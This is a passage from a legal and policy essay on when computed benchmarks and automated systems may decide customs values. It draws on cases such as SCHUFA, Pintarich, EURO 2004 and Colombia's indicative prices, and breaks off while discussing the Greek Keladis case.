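The EU's highest court has dealt with the same gap between formal and actual authority in a case about credit scores. The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

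Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Taken literally, it would let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score, and she asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further. She challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

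In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The court rejected the defence of SCHUFA, the credit agency, that it only produced the score and the bank decided about the loan. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, according to which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. As Law360 points out in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores nearly every time.

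The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. People who face an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain anything under that rule. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the lawyer Ruth Boardman writes that the ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender. The same reasoning would be useful where a private company runs a valuation model and the customs agency can't explain the model's output.

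According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, it is far from obvious that a score is a decision, and the judgment's conclusion rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and only information at another that weighs it properly, even though the credit agency did the same thing both times. This is awkward for the agency, but it seems the right way to identify a figure's authority, because the effect of a $10 benchmark on the shirt importer also depends entirely on what officers do with it.

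Applied to customs, this approach usually wouldn't cover using the figure to select declarations for inquiry, because the officer's later inquiry determines the duty. Using the figure as a floor would surely count as drawing strongly on it. So, very likely, would a presumption that importers seldom manage to rebut, or a figure that is nominally evidence but prevails in 98% of cases. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and "almost all cases" describes the lending practice before the court rather than a minimum.

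But the shirt importer may be unable to rely on Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons (human beings) and many importers are companies. A sole trader who imports the shirts in her own name could argue that the declaration is personal data and that an extra $1,200 of duty is a legal effect. A limited company importing the same shirts would have no Article 22 claim of its own. The article is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about customs valuation, even if its reasoning is helpful.

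Even the sole trader might lose, because there is an exception for decisions authorised by law. A recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble mentions monitoring and preventing tax evasion as a purpose for which legislation may authorise automated decisions. Without such authorisation, she would be in a stronger position. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if she doesn't object, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

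### Pintarich and the unread letter

The judges in SCHUFA looked at how a computer's output affected the person concerned, whereas those in the Australian case *Pintarich* looked for a human mind behind the output.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.1 million, including about A$300,000 in interest for late payment, according to the abstract of *‘It is a bad look’*, an article on the case in the *eJournal of Tax Research*. He asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in full settlement. It was unsigned, but the signature block contained the Deputy Commissioner's printed name.

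A tax officer had created the letter by entering information into a template for bulk mailings. According to an account published by Primerus, a network of law firms, he hadn't read the letter before it went out and couldn't explain how the crucial words had got into it. Mr Pintarich paid $839,115.43 on 30 January 2015. The tax office later told him it was still considering his request, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

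He went to court, arguing that the office had already exercised its discretion in the letter and couldn't exercise it again. The first judge disagreed. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he found no sign in the letter or its circumstances that the responsible officer had deliberated on or assessed the request. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges reached the same result. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and the letter was an outward act without such a conclusion.

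The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology changes how agencies make decisions, and that a person who receives an official letter should be able to rely on it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. In a comment published by the Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, a practitioner described the legal debate as intellectually engaging but of practically no help in running a modern tax system.

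The majority's test does reveal when a signature has no official's judgment behind it, since a printed name was not enough to make the letter a decision. But the test has odd results in customs. Suppose a program prints a notice that accepts a value of $4 a kilogram and charges $800, and the importer prices the shirts for sale on that basis. If no officer had considered the value, customs could later say that it had never made a decision and ask for another $1,200. Now suppose the program prints a bill for $2,000 instead. The importer could argue that there is no decision and so nothing to pay, but a court that reviews only "decisions" might refuse to review the bill for the same reason.

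One shouldn't read too much into the case. It concerned a discretion to cancel interest, not the calculation of a tax, and the agency hadn't set out to automate the decision. An officer had, more or less, made a mistake in operating the system. Where a legislature has plainly allowed an agency to use software to make a decision, a court has much less reason to look for a mental process.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

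Australia had already done this for part of its customs law. Section 126H of the *Customs Act 1901* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026), as in force on 22 January 2026, lets the head of customs arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the Act otherwise gives to officers. The relevant official "is taken to have" made any decision that the program produces. Mr Pintarich lost because no official had made a decision, and this legal fiction fills that gap. It also lets official records attribute a decision to an officer who never saw the file.

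The section requires the head of customs to control the arrangement but doesn't require anyone to check individual results. It covers Parts IV and VI of the Act, on importing and exporting, and any other provision that the head of customs adds by legislative instrument, a form of delegated law. Part IV deals with matters such as import declarations, requests for more information and permission to take goods away, according to the contents list from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel. The rules on valuing imported goods are in Part VIII, so the section covers them only if the head of customs adds them.

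On the text of the Act alone, a program may ask the importer to explain the $4 price and may release the shirts, but section 126H gives it no authority to decide that they are worth $10. An instrument could extend the section to valuation without a vote on a new Act, which would be a large change to make that way.

Australian agencies will also have to disclose more about such programs from 10 December 2026. According to the law firm Maddocks, their privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and, separately, the kinds in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The second category is broad enough to include both a figure used as evidence and a figure used as a floor. The requirement applies only if the program uses an individual's personal information, so a company that imports shirts faces the same limit as under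 the GDPR.

Germany's Fiscal Code, the general statute on tax procedure, is more demanding. Under section 155(4), which Haufe reproduces in *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, tax authorities may assess a tax entirely by automated means, using the information they hold and what the taxpayer has told them, unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The section also treats the authority's intention as fully formed when the machine finishes processing, whereas the Pintarich majority could find no mental process behind the letter.

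The tax return has a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should consider, and filling it in counts as a reason for human attention. If customs declarations had a similar field, the shirt importer could write that the shirts were last season's stock from a cancelled order and refer to the contract. An official would then see the explanation before the bill went out rather than after an appeal.

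The Code also regulates the risk management software that sorts the returns. Under section 88(5), officials must examine the cases the software flags and a sufficient number selected at random, and they must be able to choose further cases themselves. Without the random sample, the tax authorities would have the same gap in their data as a customs agency that inspects only flagged consignments.

In German tax assessment, a flagged case goes to an official. Automated assessments usually involve returns in which the software finds nothing to query, which fits a long legal tradition. As Brandt noted in an expert statement to the German parliament on the reform, the Federal Fiscal Court has held since the 1950s that tax offices need not investigate further unless doubts arise. For the shirts, the equivalent would be to clear unremarkable declarations at the declared price and send the $4 consignment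 to an officer. A system that flags the $4 price and immediately charges duty on $10 would instead automate the decision in doubtful cases.

The Code covers taxes governed by EU law, as Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* shows, but EU law takes precedence over it. Section 155(4) therefore couldn't authorise a German customs office to depart from the EU's valuation rules.

The British provision is the broadest of the three. Under section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), may do anything that tax legislation empowers one of its officers to do, with or without a computer, and with the same effect as if the officer had done it. Taxpayers had been challenging penalties on the ground that a computer, rather than an officer, had sent them the notice to file a return. Parliament responded by treating the section as always having been in force, except for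 people who had won on the point in court before 11 March 2020. The section probably covers import duty, since a tax statute, the Taxation (Cross-border Trade) Act 2018, imposes it.

Section 103 has no equivalent of the German condition. HMRC doesn't have to look for a reason to involve an official, and the section provides no box for the taxpayer to fill in. Any right to a human review must come from elsewhere in tax law.

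Provisions that let a computer program act for a customs officer do not change the rules for determining customs value. The program has the officer's powers and is subject to the same limits, including the WTO's rules on consultation and the order of valuation methods. An importer could therefore have a good case that an assessment was wrong even if the computer was entitled to make it.

### The EU AI Act

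The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 might close some of these gaps, since it protects people against risky uses of AI and doesn't depend on the GDPR's definition of a decision. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Apart from AI in regulated products such as machinery, the high-risk uses are those listed in Annex III, under eight headings that include employment, law enforcement and border control.

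Valuing goods for customs is not on the list. The border control heading concerns people who cross borders, not cargo. Undervaluation can be a crime, but under recital 59 of the Act, AI systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. That exclusion covers a model that estimates the price of the shirts to calculate duty.

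The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so a customs agency can't rely on it for all its work. Annex III includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. If investigators used a model to judge whether the $4 invoice was forged, with a view to prosecuting the importer, the high-risk rules might well apply. Oddly, a model that set the duty on every shirt entering a country could stay outside those rules until investigators used it for a single prosecution.

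The Act may not cover some valuation methods. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs from the input it receives, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude simple statistical predictions such as an average. By that standard, the lowest acceptable price, which is half of a cleaned average, is probably not AI, whereas a neural network like DATE is, even though the shirt importer who has to pay $2,000 is affected the same way by either method.

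The Act does contain something similar to a scale of authority. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. Systems that profile individuals can't use this exemption. The test would distinguish selection from a floor quite well, but it applies only to the areas listed in Annex III, and customs valuation isn't one of them.

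In late 2026 the high-risk rules do not yet apply, even to the listed uses. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed that date to 2 December 2027, with a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For now, an importer in the EU who wants to contest a computed customs value will get further with customs law than with the AI Act.

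## A model's figure as grounds for doubting an invoice

A customs officer can use a model's figure to argue that the importer didn't pay the declared price, or to argue that the importer paid a particular higher price. A $10 benchmark may be decent evidence that a declared price of $4 is false, but it is poor evidence that the shirts cost $10.

### From "unusually low" to "untrue"

The argument from a low price to a false one runs as follows.

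1. The declared price is far below the benchmark.
2. The benchmark comes from sales of comparable goods.
3. Honest buyers seldom pay so little for such goods, and importers who undervalue often declare prices this low.
4. So the declared price is more likely to be false than it seemed before the comparison.

The conclusion is modest, and it fails if the benchmark mixes designer shirts with plain ones or if large discounts are common in the trade. To conclude that the customs value is $10, the officer would also have to assume, with no support from the argument, that importers who declare a false price actually paid the average.

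The table tries the argument on three invented importers, each with 1,000 kg of shirts.

| Importer | Declared per kg | Paid per kg | Below the $5 threshold? | Duty owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance sale | $4 | $4 | Yes | $800 |
| Forged invoice, plain shirts | $4 | $7 | Yes | $1,400 |
| Forged invoice, designer shirts | $9 | $15 | No | $3,000 |

The clearance buyer took shirts left over from a cancelled order, and the $4 price is real. The importer of plain shirts agreed to pay $7, got the supplier to write an invoice for $4 and paid the rest through a relative's bank account. A model that compares $4 with the $10 benchmark gives the same result for both, because its data don't include the cancelled order or the second payment. The officer is right to doubt the forged invoice, but charging duty on $10 would overcharge even that importer, who paid $7. The importer of designer shirts,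 who evades $1,200, attracts no suspicion.

An importer's reply can change the odds that it cheated more than the model did. In the earlier example of 10,000 consignments, 1,400 of the 2,200 flagged importers (64%) had cheated. Suppose customs asks all 2,200 for proof. A quarter of the 800 honest importers can't document their price, as before, and 5% of the cheats pass with forged documents.

| | Convincing papers | No convincing papers |
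|---|---|---|
| Undervalued | 70 | 1,330 |
| Honest | 600 | 200 |
| Share undervalued | 10% | 87% |

A flag multiplies the odds of undervaluation by seven, because the threshold flags 70% of importers who undervalue and 10% of honest ones. Convincing papers divide the odds by 15, because 75% of honest importers have them but only 5% of those who undervalue do. Even when the chance of undervaluation is 87%, the officer has learnt nothing about what the shirts cost.

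These results depend on good forgeries being rare. If half the cheats could produce convincing papers, 54% of the importers with a complete file would still be cheating, and officers would have reason to keep doubting their invoices. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how far officers may take such doubts.

### EURO 2004 and the genuine invoice

In March 2014 the company EURO 2004. Hungary imported a mixed consignment from China weighing 13 tonnes gross. Customs inspected part of it, released the goods and examined the declaration afterwards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 16 June 2016*, the invoice matched the company's accounts, its proofs of payment and a bank certificate. But customs thought the prices per kilogram were exceptionally low for 150 kg of cotton oven gloves and 24 kg of microfibre floor cloths. The declared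 price of some of the goods was more than 50% below the statistical average.

Customs asked the company to show that the values were correct. The company sent nothing new and replied that it had paid the invoice price. Customs raised the value of the consignment from about €8,288 to about €9,676, which added €41 in duty and €153 in VAT. The company later told the Hungarian court that it got the low price because of good business relations.

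The Hungarian court asked whether customs could do this without disputing that the invoice and the bank certificate were genuine. The Court of Justice answered that EU law allowed it. Authenticity is a factor for customs to consider but is not decisive, and a price gap of that size "appears sufficient" to justify both doubting and rejecting the declared value.

Customs has good reason not to treat a genuine document as conclusive, because the importer who paid $3 a kilogram through a relative also has a genuine bank record of the other $4. But the ruling is hard on the clearance buyer, who can't prove that no second payment exists. That buyer can at best explain why the price was low, for example with e-mails about the cancelled order or the supplier's list of discounted stock. EURO 2004 gave customs no evidence of that kind, so the judgment doesn't settle what customs must do with a convincing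 explanation.

The shirts are priced at $4 against a benchmark of $10, which is 60% below the average. An importer who only resends the invoice could therefore lose the right to have the duty based on it. The EU's lowest acceptable price is half of a cleaned average, so any consignment priced below it has a gap as wide as the one in EURO 2004. But the judges were commenting on the facts in the file and didn't set a 50% rule. They left the Hungarian court to decide whether the doubts were valid.

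Under the ruling, customs also still had to meet the obligations in the WTO's 1994 decision on doubtful declarations, including hearing the importer and giving written reasons. If customs still rejected the price, it had to apply the other valuation methods in order, which for similar goods meant using a matching sale where possible.

It is less clear that Hungarian customs met this last requirement. It had used statistical data to analyse the unit prices that Hungarian importers paid for these types of goods, and called the result the transaction value of similar goods. Under the EU rules, that term means a customs value already determined for similar goods from their transaction value. The judges used the same term without examining whether a statistical figure met the definition. Their judgment is therefore strong authority for doubting a price because of an average, but much weaker for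 charging duty on the average. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of *Keladis* (2026), the same court allowed customs to use statistical thresholds as the customs value only in exceptional circumstances.

VATupdate's *General Court Customs T-224/25 VAM4ALL* (2025) reports that a later reference to the EU's General Court included a question about an importer's duty to keep documents on the goods' physical characteristics, reputation or quality, as well as the contract and a bank statement. Documents on the goods themselves could help an importer whose declared value is doubted on statistical grounds, because they bear on whether the benchmark comes from comparable goods, which a bank statement can't show.

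### The WCO's rules for valuation databases

The World Customs Organization is stricter than the EU judges. Under its *Guidelines on the Development and Use of a National Valuation Database*, customs cannot reject a declared value solely because it differs from the values in a database. An abnormally large difference "could constitute a potential risk factor", but officers must consider it together with other risk factors, such as missing documents or earlier problems with the importer.

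One way to reconcile this with EURO 2004 is to count the company's failure to explain its price as a second factor. That fits the facts, but the judges described the price gap itself as apparently sufficient. The WCO's guidelines can't override a ruling on EU law, but their approach is more convincing for goods as varied as shirts, because a 60% gap may mean only that the benchmark includes more expensive shirts.

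In its guidelines, the WCO also objects to applying simple price indicators to all imports as a measure of risk, as an agency would if it compared every shirt declaration with the same $5 threshold. It wants selective, targeted checks. For example, if customs has found that a buyer's relationship with its supplier lowered the price, the system can select that pair's future declarations so officers can check whether it has happened again. Customs then uses the database to look for a known problem with a particular importer, rather than to compare that importer's price with everyone else's.

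If the signs of risk are concrete, customs may ask the importer for evidence, watch its trade more closely or audit it after releasing the goods. Customs may not use the database to determine the customs value, replace the declared value or set minimum values. It must also respect the importer's right to have the goods released against a guarantee. The guidelines call for a monitoring mechanism to ensure that the agency uses the database only to assess risk and keeps it up to date.

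Business groups have complained that agencies don't stay within these limits. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2015) said a growing number of countries were using valuation databases to set reference or minimum prices. The ICC has an interest in the matter because it represents companies that would pay the extra duty, but the WCO probably wouldn't prohibit the practice so explicitly if no agencies were tempted to adopt it.

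Better records can make a comparison more useful without giving it more authority. *Valuation database as a risk assessment tool* (WCO News, 2016) describes how Ecuador's specialists left out prices with inadequate descriptions and stored photographs of inspected goods beside their prices. India's database, begun in 2004, grouped identical and similar goods, calculated weighted averages and flagged outliers to officers. A later module recognised different spellings of the same product and could sort goods by brand, model, grade, size and colour. According to the article, the aim was to make declared values easier to verify, not to reject them automatically. With such records, an officer checking the shirts could set aside the $10 average and look for an earlier consignment of plain, unbranded shirts. If customs had accepted their price and the sale met the other conditions, that sale might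 even supply a customs value.

### Thailand's rejection of cigarette prices

Customs can also fail to investigate properly when its suspicion does not come from a database. Thailand lost a WTO dispute over cigarettes that Philip Morris's Thai company bought from a related company in the Philippines. According to Davey and Maskus's *Thailand–Cigarettes (Philippines)* (2013), the case arose from the Philippines' complaint that Thai customs had systematically rejected the declared values in 2006 and 2007.

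The companies' relationship gave Thai customs a reason to look closely, much as a low price does, but not enough reason to reject the declared values. The WTO's *Philippines v. Thailand* records that the Philippines also complained that Thai customs hadn't told the importer why it thought the relationship had influenced the price and hadn't adequately explained the values it used instead. According to the Philippines' later request for another panel, the WTO adopted reports in July 2011 finding that Thailand had broken Articles 1.1 and 1.2 of the agreement by rejecting the declared values.

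The panel said it would assess the rejection on the grounds and explanation that Thai customs had provided, according to a passage quoted in a submission on the case by USTR, the American trade office. This matters for any agency that relies on a model. If the file on the shirts contained only the declared $4 and the benchmark of $10, the agency would have to defend its decision with that comparison alone.

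The dispute continued after Thai prosecutors brought charges over 272 entries of Marlboro and L&M cigarettes imported between 2003 and 2006. According to Philippine Asian News Today's *PH wins cigarette case vs Thailand*, a later panel found that the prosecutors had rejected the declared values without a valid basis. The prosecutors had not carried out an examination "apt to reveal" whether the relationship had influenced the price.

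That standard is useful outside related-party sales too, even though the duty in this case came from a provision that doesn't apply to the shirt importer. An inquiry should be able to answer the question that prompted it. Checking the importer's bank accounts and correspondence might reveal whether the buyer made a second payment, but running the shirts through a second model wouldn't, even if it produced another estimate near $10.

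### India's valuation alerts

India's customs service has a Directorate General of Valuation, which monitors the prices of sensitive goods and issues alerts to officers. The Supreme Court of India considered the legal weight of these alerts in *Century Metal Recycling Pvt. Ltd. v. Union of India* (2019). Century Metal, which made aluminium alloys from imported scrap, complained that officers at Noida had recalculated the value of its imports because of an alert from December 2016. It also said the officers almost always rejected its declared price and refused to clear the scrap unless it signed a letter accepting their value.

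An importer that refused a higher valuation faced storage and container charges while its goods waited. The company had told customs that, because of such delays, it and a sister company had paid over 250 million rupees in excess duty since August 2013. The judges accepted that officers had forced it to write a letter of consent in March 2017 and refused to treat the letter as a waiver of its rights. Increases that importers accept "voluntarily" in this way are one source of the raised values that distort valuation data.

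The officers' evidence was weak. Century Metal had declared 81.31 rupees a kilogram. Other import entries from about the same time ranged from 83.26 to 120.90 rupees, so the declared price was only about 2% below the lowest of them, and at least four were below 85 rupees. A comparison with the average alone would have hidden this. The assessment order also stated that scrap was not a uniform commodity and that values for identical or similar scrap were not available, which undermined the comparison it relied on. The judges called the rejection of the declared value fundamentally erroneous and contradictory, and quashed the order.

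The judges also partly defined the two kinds of doubt that the WTO's ministers had left undefined. An officer needs only a "reason to doubt" before asking questions, a lower standard than a reason to believe that the importer has undervalued the goods. But the doubt must have an objective basis, and the officer must give the importer a chance to resolve it. If doubt remains, the officer must record the reasons in writing before rejecting the price. The judges held that the rules imply this last duty but applied it only to future cases, leaving officers and courts to decide past ones on their facts.

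By this standard, a model's figure of $10 could prompt a question about the shirts. It could also support a rejection if the officer explained which sales it came from, why those shirts were comparable and why the importer's answer was inadequate. Writing only "below system value" would not be enough. The judges said that alerts guide officers but should not interfere with their discretion to assess the facts of each case. But in the same paragraph they allowed officers to rely on alerts for "default valuation", which presumably means the fallback method. They didn't explain what conditions an alert must meet to be used this way, so the judgment leaves some room for an alert's figure to become part of a customs value.

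In another aluminium dispute, described in a tribunal decision published on Indian Kanoon, customs gave three reasons for thinking the declared prices were too low. One was a comparison with reference values calculated from a November 2018 alert.

### India's 2023 rules

India has since written a procedure for goods that importers as a group may be undervaluing. The *Customs (Assistance in Value Declaration of Identified Imported Goods) Rules, 2023*, issued by the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs (CBIC), took effect on 11 February 2023. Under these rules, customs uses a computed figure to decide, in stages, which importers must supply more proof.

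1. A person who suspects undervaluation of a class of goods sends the Board a written reference with evidence and an estimate of its extent. Customs officers and other government departments may do so too.
2. A screening committee has up to 21 days to decide whether the case deserves detailed study.
3. An evaluation committee considers international prices, production costs, expert reports and other data. It has 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to decide whether undervaluation is likely on the balance of probabilities.
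4. If it is, the committee proposes a "precautionary unit value", the details that importers must declare and the extra documents they may have to provide.
5. The screening committee checks the report, and the Board may then issue an order that lasts for one to two years at first, with a review halfway through.

If the precautionary value for shirts were $5 a kilogram and the importer declared $4, the customs computer system could issue a request for the manufacturer's invoice, the purchase contract or a breakdown of production costs. An importer who hadn't already supplied these would have ten days to do so, and could ask to clear the goods in the meantime by providing security. If the documents satisfied the officer, the officer would have to accept the $4, and the duty would be $800. If they didn't, the case would move to the ordinary procedure for doubtful values, which the judges had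 interpreted in *Century Metal*.

So the precautionary value never becomes the customs value under these rules. CBIC's *Circular No. 01/2023-Customs* (2023) stresses that they contain no valuation method and that an officer who rejects a declared price must still write a reasoned order. It also tells officers to request documents beyond those specified sparingly and with a senior official's agreement.

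The rules limit the damage a bad threshold can do by requiring customs to set out its evidence, confine the measure to a defined class of goods and review it after a fixed time. But the measure still burdens honest importers whose prices fall below the threshold. A small trader who bought the clearance shirts from a wholesaler at a genuine price may have no access to the manufacturer's costs. The rules do not list the precautionary value among the things the Board's order must specify. Keeping it out of the order would make sense, because an importer who knew the threshold was $5 could declare $5.01.

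### Choosing what to inspect in Brazil and Morocco

Brazil's customs service has used a machine learning system called SISAM to help select imports for inspection since August 2014. Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho (2018), in *Brazil’s new integrated risk management solutions*, explain how it works. For each item on a declaration, SISAM estimates the probability of about 30 types of error, such as a wrong tariff code, a false country of origin or a missing import licence. It then estimates the probability of each possible correction and what that correction would mean for taxes and permits. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of correction *i*, *T*ᵢ the tax due after that correction and *T*₀ the tax due as declared, then, leaving permits aside,

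expected return from checking = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*T*ᵢ − *T*₀)

Suppose SISAM gave a 30% chance that the shirts belonged under a different tariff code with a duty of 35%. At the declared value of $4,000, the duty would rise from $800 to $1,400, so the expected return would be 0.3 × $600, or $180. Like DATE's revenue forecasts, this figure is for ranking inspections and isn't an amount any importer would owe.

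The declared value stays the same throughout this calculation. In *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (2015), Jambeiro Filho, who developed SISAM, mentions price as one kind of data it must handle, but the errors he lists concern classification, origin, tax treatment, licences and rates, not undervaluation. SISAM is therefore a better guide to how officers can work with a selection model than to how well a model can estimate prices.

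SISAM also explains in ordinary language why it selected an item and how it calculated the risk. Officers resisted the system when its developers first presented it, despite good test results, but became more receptive once it gave reasons. Jambeiro Filho argues that explanations let officers benefit when the system is right, lose little time when it is wrong, and add knowledge that it lacks. For example, an officer given only a risk score of 0.7 could not check the reasoning behind it, but one who saw that the system had flagged the shirts because of the word "plastic" in the description might realise that the word referred to the packaging.

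By 2018, officers were basing 30% of their decisions to check a transaction on SISAM's suggestions. This suggests that they hadn't left the choice entirely to the software, but it doesn't show how often the suggestions were correct. The people who built and ran the system reported this figure.

Six years later, Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero (2024), in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*, reported that SISAM had begun to learn from infractions discovered after clearance, which it had previously missed. They also stress that when SISAM assesses an importer, it ignores that importer's own uninspected declarations. Otherwise, an importer could teach the system to treat a false declaration as normal by repeating it often enough. A valuation model needs similar protection. If one company declared $4 for shirts hundreds of times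 without an inspection, those entries could lower the benchmark meant to expose it. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues report that people review all decisions made by Brazil's systems.

A recent example from Morocco does concern prices, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to iAfrica, customs there used AI and other risk-analysis tools to audit imports worth nearly 650 million dirhams ($65 million) and recovered close to 50 million dirhams. The report relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Hespress, and no official statement has confirmed it.

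By that account, the investigators looked for repeated imports of similar goods at very different prices. They then compared the invoices with internal databases, information from foreign customs authorities and suppliers' prices, and examined the sequence of invoices, shipments and payments. They also checked import declarations against companies' tax and financial records. Some of this evidence can reveal the price actually paid, which an unusual unit value can't. The 50 million dirhams includes fines and related charges as well as duties, so it doesn't show how far the true prices exceeded the declared ones. The sources also don't include the number of importers whose low prices turned out to be genuine.

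## Minimum values and statistical prices that set duty

After customs rejects the declared $4, it still needs a figure on which to charge duty. A statistical price can be that figure only under the fallback method, if at all, and even there Article 7.2 of the WTO agreement prohibits seven kinds of figure. The bans that matter most for valuation models are those on minimum values, arbitrary or fictitious values, and any system that accepts the higher of two alternative values.

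### What the bans guard against

A minimum value raises the tax on cheap goods without any change to the published tariff. WTO members promise one another not to charge more than an agreed rate of duty on a product, and a minimum value lets a country get round that promise. With duty rate *r*, minimum value *m* and a true price *p* below the minimum,

effective duty rate = *r* × *m* / *p*

A 20% duty on $4 shirts becomes an effective 25% if the minimum value is $5, and 50% if it is $10. An importer of $12 shirts still pays 20%. The extra duty falls entirely on the cheapest suppliers, so domestic shirt makers have good reason to favor minimum values.

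Customs agencies have a better reason to like minimum values, since an officer who can't accept a value below $5 can't take a bribe to accept $1, and a poor country may not have the staff to check invoices. Because of these concerns, the WTO Customs Valuation Agreement let developing countries that already used official minimum values reserve the right to keep them for a limited time. They needed a reservation because the agreement otherwise prohibits minimum values.

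The preamble to the WTO agreement lists excluding arbitrary or fictitious values as an aim of the whole system, but the agreement defines neither word. In ordinary usage, a value is arbitrary if nothing connects it with the goods, as when an officer picks $8 because it lies roughly between two other numbers. A computed average isn't arbitrary in that sense, because anyone with the same data and formula would get the same result, but it can still be fictitious. If half of all shirts cost $4 a kilogram and half cost $16, the average is $10, a price nobody has paid.

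The ban on taking the higher of two values addresses a bias that can arise even when both figures are honest. Suppose the shirts are really worth $7 a kilogram and customs has two independent ways to estimate this, each equally likely to give $6 or $8. Either method is right on average. If customs always takes the higher result, it will arrive at $8 three times out of four, and the average value will be

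¾ × $8 + ¼ × $6 = $7.50

Customs would overcharge importers by 7% on average, even without making up any figures. The WTO's method for identical goods tends to undercharge them, because it requires customs to use the lowest price when several sales qualify.

A floor rule conflicts with two of these bans because it treats the model's figure as a minimum value and always picks the higher of two alternatives. A better model wouldn't help, because neither ban depends on how accurate the figure is.

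### Colombia's indicative prices

The first WTO panel to apply these bans dealt with goods much like the invented shirts. In June 2007 Colombia issued resolutions that set "indicative prices" for certain goods, including textiles, clothing and footwear. Panama, whose Colón Free Zone re-exports such goods, complained the following month. According to USTR's *Indicative Prices and Restrictions on Ports of Entry*, Panama alleged that importers had to pay duties and taxes on the indicative price instead of a value found by the agreed methods.

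Colombia replied that the prices were a means of customs control, so the valuation rules didn't apply to them. The panel examined how Colombia used the prices, regardless of what Colombia called them. In a passage reproduced in the WTO's *Customs Valuation Agreement* (2020), a chapter of its index of rulings, the panel described customs valuation as "the process of determining the monetary worth or price of imported goods" to levy duties. It then asked whether the indicative prices served that purpose.

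In its April 2009 report, *Colombia – Ports of Entry*, a WTO panel held that Colombia had departed from the required sequence of valuation methods, used minimum values and accepted the higher of two alternative values. To get goods released, importers had to pay on the indicative price or the declared price, whichever was higher. Colombia had once made a reservation for minimum values, but Panama argued that it had expired, according to the report.

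With an indicative price of $5, the importer of $4 shirts would have paid $1,000 and an importer of $6 shirts $1,200. An agency that ran a neural network every night to update the $5 would have the same legal problem. Its indicative prices would probably be more accurate, but they would still replace every lower price regardless of the evidence.

In USTR's *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States* (2008), American officials told the panel that reports of widespread use of indicative or database prices were "troubling and a source of serious concern". They also noted that no panel had analysed the provisions before.

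Colombia had also limited the ports through which textiles from Panama could enter. The WTO's general agreement on trade in goods has an exception for measures needed to enforce customs law, which a government worried about fraud would naturally invoke. According to *Colombia*, an academic paper on a later textile dispute, the panel found that this exception did not justify Colombia's breaches of the agreement. The paper adds that Colombia introduced its 2007 measures even though it had agreed a customs cooperation protocol with Panama to investigate and prevent infringements. Officials could presumably have used the protocol to ask what exporters in Panama had declared for particular consignments.

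Colombia's scheme was an easier case than most because the indicative price applied to all low declarations for the listed goods, whether or not customs had found anything wrong with the invoice. Greek customs, by contrast, used a statistical price only after uncovering what looked like organised fraud.

### The Turkish textiles in *Keladis*

In 2014 a trader known in the proceedings as HF imported textiles from Türkiye into Greece. The goods were exempt from customs duty but subject to import VAT, which Greece charged on the customs value. Greek customs examined the declarations in 2016 and concluded that HF's imports were part of a smuggling scheme. The customs lawyer Biermasz (2026) recounts in *Conditions for applying the “lowest acceptable price” in customs valuation* that the authorities decided importers had set the values in 289 declarations too low, either carelessly or deliberately.

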